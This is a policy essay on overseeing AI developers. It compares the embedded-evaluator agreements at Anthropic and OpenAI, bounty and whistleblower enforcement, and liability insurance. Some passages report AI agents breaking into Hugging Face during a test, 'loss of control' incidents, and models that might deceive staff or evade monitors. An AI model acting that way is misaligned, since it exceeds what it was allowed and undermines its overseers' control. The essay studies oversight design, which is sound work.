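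OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if providing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. That promise is difficult to enforce, since Apollo would have to judge OpenAI's reason for withholding a document without reading it. Apollo can still tell readers that it asked and did not get an answer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the deal.

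The rules for conversations with staff are tighter. OpenAI chooses which employees may talk to Apollo, although Apollo can suggest people. If anyone else approaches Apollo, OpenAI must be told before they have a substantive conversation. An engineer who thinks a manager is hiding a problem therefore couldn't discuss it with Apollo without the company knowing first, and might well decide to keep quiet.

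The attestation requirement also covers what employees say. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the system's logs. Otherwise Apollo must leave the claim out, but it can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule has a reasonable purpose, because a single employee may be mistaken or bear a grudge, but it also lets OpenAI keep a true claim out of the report when Apollo can't establish it independently.

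Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI will see the report before release and can request redactions of non-public information. If Transluce objects, it can complain to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go to the committee directly. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

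Transluce has editorial control over its report, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will examine at least one. This is a serious gap because if Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving OpenAI's staff, the full finding would go to the committee but not to the public. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test, so OpenAI would have a weak argument that an unreleased model poses little danger to the public.

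| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Particular models, tests and records; evaluators can ask for more |
| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo may talk to employees OpenAI has approved, and must inform OpenAI before talking properly to others |
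| Publication | No veto over findings | No veto over findings, but Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models, and Apollo cannot publish employees' claims without confirmation |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined categories, which METR can dispute in public | Confidential or non-public information; evaluators can say how redactions affected their conclusions |
| Payment | None | None for Transluce; OpenAI covers its computing |
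| Length | Began in October 2026 | Four months for Apollo; six weeks for Transluce |

### The argument over Altman's promise

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. He said the evaluators would have "employee-like access", but many safety researchers think the November agreements fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work, and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that outside researchers need those conversations because employees "tell you what you're missing".

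Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found another limit in a footnote to OpenAI's announcement, which describes METR's assignment as "less expansive" than METR had proposed. In October METR had published a plan for assessing the worst that a developer's agents might plausibly do. It said that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. It also wanted private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about redactions. (Mother Jones is not a neutral party, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

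OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they heard informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as "deep" and said it covered the tools and models that matter most for checking safety claims.

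The critics have the stronger argument. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. There were no standards when Altman made his promise either, and Anthropic had shown a month before OpenAI's announcement that a company could offer more. Mowshowitz, who agrees that OpenAI has not met the pledge, notes that *Our first phase of embedded assessments* mentions OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord but leaves out Altman's. The accord's commitments are much weaker, so OpenAI may well be keeping them while backing away from Altman's promise.

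But it would be unfair to judge Anthropic only by its arrangement with METR and OpenAI only by its shortcomings. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish anything, while Transluce can publish without OpenAI's permission.

The agreements are also a large improvement on what OpenAI offered after the Hugging Face attack. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit initially had two days on site, and two more visits brought the total to six, so they had at most 18 working days between them. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or nearly 140 working days, to study how fast Anthropic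 is improving its models. They also held about fifteen interviews.

### What an evaluator could do to a company

So far, AI companies have controlled their relationships with evaluators. None of the published accounts describes an evaluator demanding money, threatening to reveal a secret or timing a report to hurt a company. METR accepted a narrower assignment from OpenAI than it had wanted. Even so, an evaluator inside a company gains several potential sources of power.

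Control over a public verdict gives an evaluator leverage over the company. METR published its study of Anthropic's pace on 5 November, and the company was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company hopes to raise $50 billion and that a worrying report would lower its share price by 2%. Postponing the report until after the sale would be worth $1 billion to the company, more than 70 times what METR received in 2024. A dishonest evaluator could ask for money, wider access or a change in company policy in return for waiting. The company could also make the first offer. Fixing the publication date before the evaluator knows what it will find guards against both.

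An evaluator's findings could also matter in court. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, California's attorney general sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An evaluator's report would help the state's case if it found that OpenAI's monitors missed such behaviour, and the company's if it found that they worked well. Influencing these reports becomes more valuable as their stakes rise.

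An evaluator's verdict is harder to dispute when the evidence behind it is secret. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from speeding up further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. He reports that the study still persuaded many people to expect faster progress, though they had to take an important step of the argument on trust. An Anthropic co-founder said he agreed with many of METR's conclusions. If he had thought METR was wrong about the bottlenecks, he could not have explained why without disclosing the information the company had redacted.

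Redactions protect careless or biased evaluators as well as secretive companies. An evaluator can excuse a weak argument by saying that it isn't allowed to publish the supporting evidence. Readers will tend to blame the company, and because they will often be right, a false excuse is more convincing.

METR's remaining source of power is its scarcity. It is the only evaluator in Anthropic's highest tier, and it also has an agreement with OpenAI. A company that has publicly welcomed METR would find it embarrassing to remove the team, especially just before a share sale or after a bad report. If METR threatened to leave, the company would face having to explain the departure and might have no replacement of similar standing. In the earlier fee calculation, publicly welcoming METR raises the company's loss from going without an evaluator. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has welcomed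 embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight. Microsoft, as a major AI developer, has an interest in weak evaluators, but his concern is reasonable.

This power would probably show up first as requests for more access and influence, since METR refuses payment. Such requests are difficult to judge from outside. METR's October proposal, for example, would give evaluators more control over their investigations and also make the investigations better. A person familiar with METR's talks with Anthropic told Reuters that the company had recently become more open in them. If METR pressed for that openness, most readers would welcome that use of its influence. It would be more worrying if an evaluator made its cooperation conditional on a company supporting a particular law or excluding a rival evaluator. The published accounts of the 2026 agreements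 describe no such conditions.

### Clauses that limit an evaluator's power

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. This removes the incentive to write a flattering report and stops staff from profiting directly if they know of bad news before the market does. The rule would not stop an evaluator from owning shares in a competitor, which might gain from a harsh report. A ban should therefore cover shares in every large AI developer and bets that those shares will fall. It should also apply to an evaluator's managers and major donors if they can influence the findings.

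An evaluator that works for several developers can also pass secrets between them. It might do this unintentionally, by suggesting to one company a technique it saw at another. Limiting each evaluator to one developer would prevent this but would waste scarce expertise and leave the evaluator dependent on a single company. It makes more sense to assign different staff to rival developers and require a waiting period before anyone switches between them. OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

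A right of reply protects a company from an evaluator's mistakes. The evaluator sends the company its draft, the company has a fixed period to point out errors, and the evaluator publishes the company's response with the report. The period has to be short and must not depend on the company's agreement, or the company could use it to delay bad news. An advance copy, such as the one OpenAI will receive from Transluce, would work as a right of reply if it came with a deadline.

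A public reply cannot address evidence that the public is not allowed to see, so somebody else has to read the unredacted report. Transluce will give its full findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which could notice any exaggeration in the published version. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, so it is better placed to protect the company from an unfair report than the public from a lenient one. California's proposal to send verifiers' unredacted findings to the state would provide a more neutral reader, as long as the state had people who could understand them. A second evaluator with the same clearance could also read the full report and would be more likely to spot a bad argument, but it might be tempted to defend a fellow evaluator or discredit a competitor.

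Evaluators can check one another's work only if they examine the same thing. OpenAI has four evaluators, but they mostly examine different subjects. Apollo and METR will both look for misbehaviour in training, so a large disagreement between them would be informative. But no one besides Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for deception, so no other evaluator would be in a position to catch its mistakes. A company could avoid this problem by giving two evaluators the same important question and dividing the rest between them. That would cost more than dividing all the work, but much less than duplicating it.

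Evaluators can answer some questions without learning any secrets. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's owner. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), both sides first approved the code that would run there. Google then supplied the model in encrypted form and AVERI supplied encrypted test questions, so Google could not prepare the model for the questions and AVERI could not copy the model. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers.

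An evaluator that tests a model through an enclave never holds the company's secrets, so it cannot threaten to reveal them, and a replacement can start without having to learn them. Enclaves suit fixed sets of questions, such as whether a model will give harmful advice, but evaluators cannot use them to find out whether employees are ignoring a safety rule or whether a training run is rewarding deception. A company could use enclaves for routine tests and admit embedded evaluators only for questions that require reading documents and talking to staff. Fewer people would then know its most valuable secrets, and more organisations could compete for the routine work.

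## Paying private parties to catch violations

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI see what those companies agree to show them. An employee who reports a violation for a reward doesn't need the company's agreement, and neither does an outsider who infers one from public records. Rewards can therefore help uncover violations that a company would hide from its evaluators. But people rewarded for reporting violations may pursue trivial ones, or take money from the offender to keep quiet about serious ones.

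### Too much enforcement, or too little

*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) proposed that private individuals and firms investigate offences, prosecute the offenders and keep the whole fine. Enforcers who lost a case would pay the defendant's legal costs. The main argument for the scheme was that it would stop bribery. An inspector on a salary gains nothing from a $1 million fine, so an offender can buy him off with a small bribe, whereas an enforcer entitled to the whole fine has little reason to accept less than $1 million.

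Landes and Posner (1975), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, replied that such enforcers would do too much. What deters an offender is roughly the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose each offence does $200,000 of harm. The state could catch every offender and fine each one $200,000, or catch one in five and fine each one $1 million. The expected fine is the same, but catching one in five takes far fewer investigators. Private enforcers, however, respond to the $1 million. They will take on more cases as long as:

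chance of success × reward > cost of the case

The state raised the fine to save on investigators, but the higher fine attracts more of them until, at the limit, they spend $1 million for every offender they catch. If they catch half of all offenders, the expected fine is $500,000, two and a half times the harm.

Private enforcers would also punish conduct that nobody meant to forbid. Legislators cannot describe harmful conduct exactly, so most rules also cover some harmless conduct. Public officials usually ignore it, but an enforcer paid per conviction would not. Landes and Posner point out that making the loser pay the winner's legal costs doesn't help, because the defendant did break the rule. An AI developer that filed a report one day late would lose in court even if the delay harmed no one. Landes and Posner did not conclude that public enforcement is better, since they were comparing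 private enforcers with an ideal public agency, and real agencies also waste money and play favourites.

Polinsky (1979), in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, found that the error can go the other way. Private enforcers stay in business only if:

chance of catching an offender × fine × number of offences ≥ cost of enforcement

When an offence is very harmful, the state wants to deter almost everyone, which leaves few fines to collect. Suppose hunters could catch nine in ten violations by AI developers by spending $30 million a year, and each violation carries a $100 million fine. At five violations a year, they collect $450 million. If deterrence cuts violations to one every ten years, the hunters collect an average of $9 million a year and lose $21 million a year. Some of them will quit, and violations will rise again. A public agency could keep spending the $30 million because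 it doesn't have to break even.

A higher reward can correct this if many hunters compete. It may not work on a monopolist, which knows that it loses income when it deters offenders. In one of Polinsky's examples, a monopolist never catches more than half of the offenders, however large the reward.

A reward that outweighs the penalty can lead people to stage violations and share the money. Under an English law of 1744, anyone who handed a beggar to a magistrate earned ten shillings, while the beggar spent a few days in a house of correction. Garoupa and Klerman's *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement* cites a historian's finding that people commonly paid others to beg and then split the reward.

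Both errors are plausible for AI. Hunters would probably enforce paperwork duties too eagerly, because those violations are easy to find and prove. They would probably do too little about secret and very dangerous projects, which should be rare and hard for outsiders to detect.

### Fine-insured bounties for dangerous AI

The economist Robin Hanson proposes combining rewards with compulsory insurance in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, published on Overcoming Bias. Everyone would have to carry insurance covering legal penalties up to at least a few million dollars, and the state would punish nearly every crime with a fine. A bounty hunter would collect evidence at its own expense, prove the case in court and receive a bounty. The state would set the fine and the bounty separately, using the fine to influence how hard insurers and their clients work to prevent the crime and the bounty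 to influence how hard hunters look for it. Hunters could also earn bounties by exposing other enforcers, which Hanson hopes would stop them from protecting one another as police officers sometimes do.

A website called Extinction Bounties applies the scheme to AI development. In its main example, a developer that secretly trains a dangerous model is fined $50 million, which its insurer would pay because few start-ups could. The hunter, who might be an employee, receives $10 million if the case ends in a conviction. Insurers would have a reason to supervise their clients. According to Extinction Bounties' *But Who Would Insure a Criminal?*, hunters would start watching any client that an insurer dropped.

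Setting the fine is difficult. Hanson would divide the harm from one more offence by the chance of catching the offender, then add the cost of enforcement. Suppose a training run has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive. That is 8,000 expected deaths, or $80 billion in expected harm at $10 million per life. If hunters catch one offender in ten, the fine should be at least $800 billion, which no insurer could pay. Any practical fine would therefore be far too low by this formula, and the state would need a high chance of detection to compensate. It would also have to punish the training run itself, since nobody could collect a fine after the disaster.

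Some violations would also be hard to prove. A court could establish whether a developer exceeded a fixed limit on computing power without a licence, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether a model was "dangerous" before it had hurt anyone. Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* acknowledges that large fines for vaguely defined offences could frighten researchers away from useful work, including work on AI safety.

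Much of the evidence would also be on a developer's private servers. Hanson suggests that hunters might receive special powers to override privacy, and temporary exclusive rights to the evidence they find, but he leaves the details open. Exclusive rights would stop one hunter from profiting from another's investigation. But they would also leave fewer people able to expose the offender, who could then more easily pay them to stay silent.

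### The price of a hunter's silence

Suppose a hunter can prove that a developer broke a rule carrying a $1 million fine, and the law gives the hunter the whole fine. (All figures here are invented.) The hunter has an 80% chance of winning and would spend $50,000 on the case, so it expects to gain $750,000. The developer expects to lose $800,000 to the fine and $150,000 to legal costs, or $950,000 in total. If the developer offers $900,000 now, both do better than they expect to in court.

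The developer has still paid almost as much as it expected to lose, so most of the deterrent remains. But nobody else learns about the violation, and if it involved an unsafe model, the developer may keep using it.

Now suppose the law cuts the hunter's reward to $200,000 to prevent too much enforcement. The hunter expects only $110,000 from going to court, so the developer might buy its silence for $200,000 or $300,000. Three things could discourage this deal. If rival hunters have a 60% chance of proving the violation anyway, the hunter's silence is worth only 40% as much to the developer. A ban on private settlements might expose each side to a 30% chance of a $1 million fine, an expected penalty of $300,000. The state could also pay the hunter an extra $400,000 for reporting the developer's offer.

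| Arrangement | Least the hunter accepts | Most the developer pays | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter gets the whole fine | $750,000 | $950,000 | Yes |
| Hunter gets $200,000 | $110,000 | $950,000 | Yes |
| $200,000 reward, with rivals | $110,000 | $380,000 | Yes |
| $200,000 reward, with a ban | $410,000 | $650,000 | Yes |
| $200,000 reward, with rivals and a ban | $410,000 | $80,000 | No |
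| $200,000 reward, with rivals and a reward for reporting the offer | $510,000 | $380,000 | No |

If the hunter had been entitled to the whole fine, rivals alone would have prevented the deal. With the smaller reward, preventing it takes a combination of measures.

English history supports this reasoning. From the sixteenth century, private "informers" prosecuted many minor offences and usually received half of the fine. The law forbade them to settle privately, but Garoupa and Klerman describe the ban as largely unenforceable. Competition among informers prevented settlements somewhat better, because well-known offenders refused to pay one informer when another could still prosecute them. Elizabeth I and James I sometimes gave a single person the sole right to prosecute an offence, and these monopolists were notorious for blackmail. Complaints about one of them, Sir Stephen Proctor, forced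 James to imprison him in the Tower of London.

Competition for a bounty protects the public only if several people know about the offence. If only five engineers know about an AI developer's worst violations, opening the bounty to the entire world adds no competitors. Making each of the five eligible for a reward would help, because the developer would have to buy the silence of all of them.

An older English remedy was to continue the case after the accuser dropped it. In the early thirteenth century, victims settled about 40% of the private prosecutions known as appeals. Royal judges then began sending abandoned cases to a jury, so paying off the accuser no longer protected the accused. Settlements became less common, but the number of appeals also fell by more than half. Accusers had never received an official reward, and without the chance of a settlement many had no reason to come forward.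 A state that blocks private settlements therefore needs to pay accusers enough to bring cases.

In Overcoming Bias' *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, Hanson thinks fines should be much larger than bounties, sometimes more than three times as large. Competing hunters will spend about as much as they earn, so if the bounty were close to the fine, most of the social cost of the crime would come from catching criminals, and legalising the activity might be cheaper. But the gap lets a hunter blackmail an offender for more than the bounty and less than the fine. Hanson lists several obstacles to these secret deals. Another hunter may find the same evidence. The blackmailer may be bluffing, or recording the conversation to use in court. The blackmailer can also come back for more money, so the offender has to spread the payments over time.

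Hanson doesn't think these obstacles are enough when the gap is large. He would ban deals and most other contact between hunters and insurers, which he says partly reverses his earlier view of blackmail. The drawback is that a hunter who sees a crime coming could no longer sell the insurer a warning. Hanson accepts this and expects insurers to spot most such dangers themselves.

That is a poor trade for AI, where preventing one disaster could matter more than a hundred convictions. Hanson would also tolerate blackmail by amateurs who stumble on evidence, because they waste little effort on investigation. But many of the best-placed AI hunters would be amateurs of this kind, employees who saw something at work. Hanson considers the resources hunters use, but not the public's interest in learning that a dangerous model exists. It would be better for the state to pay for the warning, so that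 a hunter could earn money by preventing a violation without negotiating with the developer or its insurer.

### Whistleblower rewards under the False Claims Act

The US False Claims Act, passed in 1863, lets private people sue on the federal government's behalf when someone defrauds it. The people who sue receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers, according to Right Now Oregon's *False Claims Act recoveries hit record $6.8 billion in fiscal year 2025* (2026).

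The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports that whistleblowers filed 1,297 of these suits in the year to September 2025 and the government opened 401 investigations, so private parties began about three-quarters of the new cases. Whistleblower suits, most of them filed in earlier years, produced about $5.3 billion of the year's $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments. The $6.8 billion total and the number of new whistleblower suits were both records.

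The total somewhat overstates what the government has received. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026) notes that it includes judgments under appeal, among them one for $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen. National Law Review's *DOJ Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries in FY 2025* (2026) reports recoveries of $3.0 billion in private suits that the government joined and $2.3 billion in suits that whistleblowers pursued without it. The second figure includes the Janssen judgment and would be about $0.7 billion otherwise.

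These figures are good evidence that rewards bring out information, but weaker evidence of deterrence, because recoveries can also rise when there is more fraud. More than $5.7 billion of the year's total concerned health care, where the government has billing records and can calculate what it lost. Most AI safety violations would leave no overpaid bill from which to calculate a loss.

The Act allows an offender to pay far more than the whistleblower earns, but it makes it difficult for the offender to buy the whistleblower's silence. Once someone has filed a suit, nobody can drop it without written consent from both the court and the Attorney General. A whistleblower who signs away the right to sue before filing may still be able to sue, because courts have refused to enforce such agreements when the government did not know about the allegations.

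The government can take over a suit, or end one over the whistleblower's objection. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that the government must join the case before ending it, but can join late. Judges should then grant nearly all reasonable requests to dismiss. In that case, officials had decided that the likely recovery did not justify the documents and testimony they would have to supply. The power to dismiss restores some of the discretion that Landes and Posner thought private enforcement would remove. It also allows an administration to protect a company it likes, so the public should be able to read the reasons for a dismissal.

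### Proposition 65 and the business of settling

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to listed chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. If public prosecutors do not act within 60 days of receiving notice of a violation, a private party can sue even if it was not harmed. The penalty can reach $2,500 a day for each violation. The private party keeps a quarter and can also recover its lawyers' fees.

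Lawyers' fees have become the larger reward. According to the California Attorney General's figures, businesses paid about $35 million in more than 800 private settlements in 2018, and roughly three-quarters went to lawyers' fees and costs. The average settlement was a little over $40,000, much less than the usual cost of defending a case through trial.

A business may settle even if it has done nothing wrong. Suppose an innocent developer would spend $300,000 defending itself and has a 5% chance of losing $1 million. Fighting the case would cost it $350,000 on average, so a bounty hunter could demand up to that much to settle. Extinction Bounties argues that hunters have little reason to make baseless claims because they earn money only from convictions. This no longer holds if they can also earn money from settlements.

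Proposition 65 has done some good by leading manufacturers to remove lead and other chemicals from products to avoid printing a warning or facing a lawsuit. But people can cheaply file many similar cases over missing warnings, and they could do the same if a rule required AI companies to publish disclosures. A bounty hunter could use software to check thousands of chatbots for a missing notice. Checking whether a company followed its own safety procedures would usually matter more, but it would take far more work.

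Patent assertion firms provide evidence about whom private enforcers choose to sue. These firms make no products and earn money by claiming that other companies have infringed their patents. In *Patent Trolls*, Cohen, Gurun and Kominers found that they tend to sue companies that have plenty of cash, even from a business unrelated to the patent, and companies that are busy with other lawsuits or seem likely to settle. The companies they sue later innovate less. An inventor's interests would not explain why unrelated cash attracts lawsuits, although defenders of patent assertion say that it helps small inventors get paid by large companies.

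AI bounty hunters might likewise pick a developer that was about to sell shares and wanted a quick settlement. Richer AI companies also tend to have more powerful models, so hunters who chose the richest targets would sometimes pursue the developers that most needed scrutiny. They would still neglect a small, reckless developer that could not pay. Compulsory insurance would make such a developer worth suing, which is an advantage of Hanson's scheme.

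### Private suits and rewards in current AI laws

The main American laws on advanced AI leave penalties to public officials. Under California's SB 53, only the state's Attorney General can sue for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on the attorney general and creates no right for private parties to sue. Texas's general AI law does the same. In the European Union, the European Commission and national authorities are responsible for fines under the AI Act.

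SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers. If their employer retaliates, they can sue and recover lawyers' fees, but they earn no reward for reporting. A share of the penalty would not be very tempting anyway. At the False Claims Act's rates, the largest reward for one violation would be $300,000, and a senior AI researcher may own company shares worth many times that.

California's SB 243, passed in 2025, lets a person injured by a companion chatbot operator's violation sue for an injunction, lawyers' fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The injury requirement excludes the professional plaintiffs who sue under Proposition 65 without having been injured themselves. But if 100,000 users could each show an injury from the same violation, the minimum damages would be $100 million, so lawyers would have a strong reason to look for such violations.

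Older laws may already reward some reports about AI safety. A developer that lied about safety testing to win a federal contract could face a suit under the False Claims Act. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, and it could penalize a company that hid a serious safety problem from investors. The SEC's program will matter more as AI developers sell shares to the public. Neither law covers a dangerous act unless the developer has misled the government or investors about it.

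### Designing a reward for AI violations

A legislature should reserve rewards for violations that a court can establish from evidence, such as a concealed incident, a falsified test or documents withheld from a verifier. Whether a safety framework is good enough is a matter of judgement, and bounty hunters should not make that judgement because they profit from one answer. Missing notices and late filings are simple to prove, but they don't need rewards because officials can easily find them.

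Insiders should receive a share of the fine large enough to compensate them for a damaged career but well below 100%. Landes and Posner noticed that an offender could arrange for a friend to report him and then collect the reward. This cancels the punishment if the reward equals the fine, but if the reward is a fifth of the fine, the offender recovers only that fifth. A developer that promptly reports its own violation could pay a lower fine, as Hanson suggests, but nobody should receive a bounty for that report.

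A share of the fine is not enough of a reward for catching the most dangerous violations, because successful deterrence leaves few fines to share. A public fund could instead pay a fixed reward for evidence that stops a violation before it does harm. Officials would have to refuse payment to anyone who had helped cause the danger, or risk repeating the mistake of the vagrancy law.

Settlements should need approval from both a court and the Attorney General, and the published terms should include the lawyers' fees. If a hunter drops a case, the state should be able to continue it and still pay the hunter for the evidence. A court could also make hunters pay the defendant's costs in baseless cases, but only for claims the hunter knew, or should have known, were false. A broader rule might deter honest employees with modest savings.

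Verifiers and embedded evaluators should not earn bounties for violations at the companies they examine. This would make developers even more reluctant to let them in, and an evaluator that noticed a small problem might wait for it to become a violation that earned a bounty. But their staff should be able to claim a reward for exposing a bribe paid to their own employer, since they may be the only people outside the developer who know about it.

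## Insurers and AI developers as enforcers

An insurer loses money when an AI developer it covers causes harm. This gives it a reason to be strict that a verifier hired by the developer lacks. Leading developers also have reasons to enforce safety rules on others, since one company's accident could damage the whole industry and strict rules could slow down rivals. Insurers and developers may therefore enforce safety rules without being hired to. But both also have other business interests, which can conflict with safety.

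### Insurers instead of hired verifiers

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes that the United States require AI developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers check them. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston and a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, argues that this would correct the incentives created when developers pay their own verifiers. An insurer loses money on claims if it underestimates a risk and loses the developer's business if it overestimates one. Insurers could employ the same specialists as a verifier, or hire an evaluator, which would then answer to an insurer with money at stake.

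The insurer would base its premium on what it could observe, such as how much computing power the developer uses for training, how its models perform in safety tests and how it releases them. If the insurer couldn't tell how dangerous a model was, it would charge extra, so the developer could lower its premium by sharing more information. Policies would last a year and cover the whole company. Ordinary updates wouldn't need a new policy, but a major training run or a decision to let anyone download a model would lead to a new assessment. If inspectors found weak security, the insurer could refuse to continue cover until the developer fixed it.

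Exclusions discipline a developer by leaving it to pay for certain risks itself, such as harm caused by untested models. The insurer can also make the developer pay part of every loss, or reject a claim if the developer broke the policy's terms (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*).

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else will pay for its mistakes, an effect economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's supervision outweighs this effect, which is most likely where companies would otherwise be far too careless. AI developers seem to fit, since they are racing for customers, often have overconfident founders, and could not pay for the worst damage they might do. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though he says it did not fund the research.

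Under Weil's scheme, the government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, but it would not have to judge which models were safe. Insurers already file their rates with state regulators, who would be responsible for monitoring prices. California's laws on verifiers give nobody that job. A regulator used to car insurance might still struggle to tell whether an AI developer's premium was excessive.

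### Catastrophes that insurers could not pay for

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer carries $10 billion of insurance cover. Each year it has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident that does $10 billion of harm, and a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that does $1 trillion. The insurer pays at most $10 billion in either case.

| Event | Expected harm per year | Expected insurance payment per year |
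|---|---|---|
| Serious accident | $100 million | $100 million |
| Catastrophe | $1 billion | $10 million |

Halving the chance of a serious accident would save the insurer $50 million a year. Halving the chance of a catastrophe would prevent ten times as much expected harm but save the insurer only $5 million, so the insurer would barely lower the premium for a precaution that did so.

Weil accepts that an insurer has no more at stake in an extreme catastrophe than a paid auditor does. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. He also argues that many precautions reduce both these risks and the ones that premiums do reflect. The containment failures behind the Hugging Face attack, for instance, could also lead to something much worse. This argument is convincing for security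 and containment, but less so for research into whether a model is deceiving its developer, because a deceptive model might cause no claims until it caused an enormous one.

Other schemes would make more money available to cover the largest harms. Weil suggests making every leading developer pay a share if one of them causes a catastrophe. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), developers would then have a reason to monitor one another, and might set up a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers), as many large American law firms have done. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers deposit money they could lose if a defined disaster occurs. The money would be available when needed, but investors would ignore any harm beyond their deposits.

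Trout (2024) proposes that developers pay a risk-based fee for each large training run into a compulsory disaster insurance programme. A public fee could reflect the full expected harm of a catastrophe, because it would not have to depend on what a private insurer could pay. But to calculate that fee, officials would need much of the expertise that Weil's scheme was designed to do without.

### What AI insurers offered and excluded in 2026

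Many insurers spent 2026 preparing to avoid AI risks. New standard forms that took effect in January let them exclude injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI, as National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains. By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Insurers don't necessarily use the exclusions they file. AIG told the Wall Street Journal that it adopts the standard forms automatically, in a story carried by Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, warned that it would advise clients to go elsewhere if insurers imposed AI exclusions.

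Cyber insurers have moved in the opposite direction and often cover AI explicitly. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. Some policies also exclude a single AI failure that hits many customers at once. Munich Re offers up to $50 million to cover errors by AI models. From January 2027, the insurer Cowbell will cover small and medium-sized businesses whose AI agents exceed their authority or act without a required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

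These policies are far smaller than the largest developers need. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts OpenAI's cover for AI risks at roughly $300 million. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as Sellers reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026). In its IPO filing, Anthropic warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

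Small policies also give insurers little leverage. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares in November (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). A company with that much money can pay for ordinary harms itself and would hardly change its research to keep a $50 million policy. *Investigating an insurance for AI startup*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that the leading developers are bad customers for this reason, and because they understand the risks far better than an insurer could.

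Weil points out that insurers covered satellites before any had been lost and reactors before any had melted down. They needed only a price at which they were willing to sell cover. But even if insurers agree on a price, limited data weakens the incentive to be careful. Suppose an accurate premium would be $20 million for a careful developer and $100 million for a careless one. An insurer that can't tell them apart might charge both $60 million. The careless developer then saves nothing by improving, and if insurance is compulsory, the careful developer has to subsidise the careless one.

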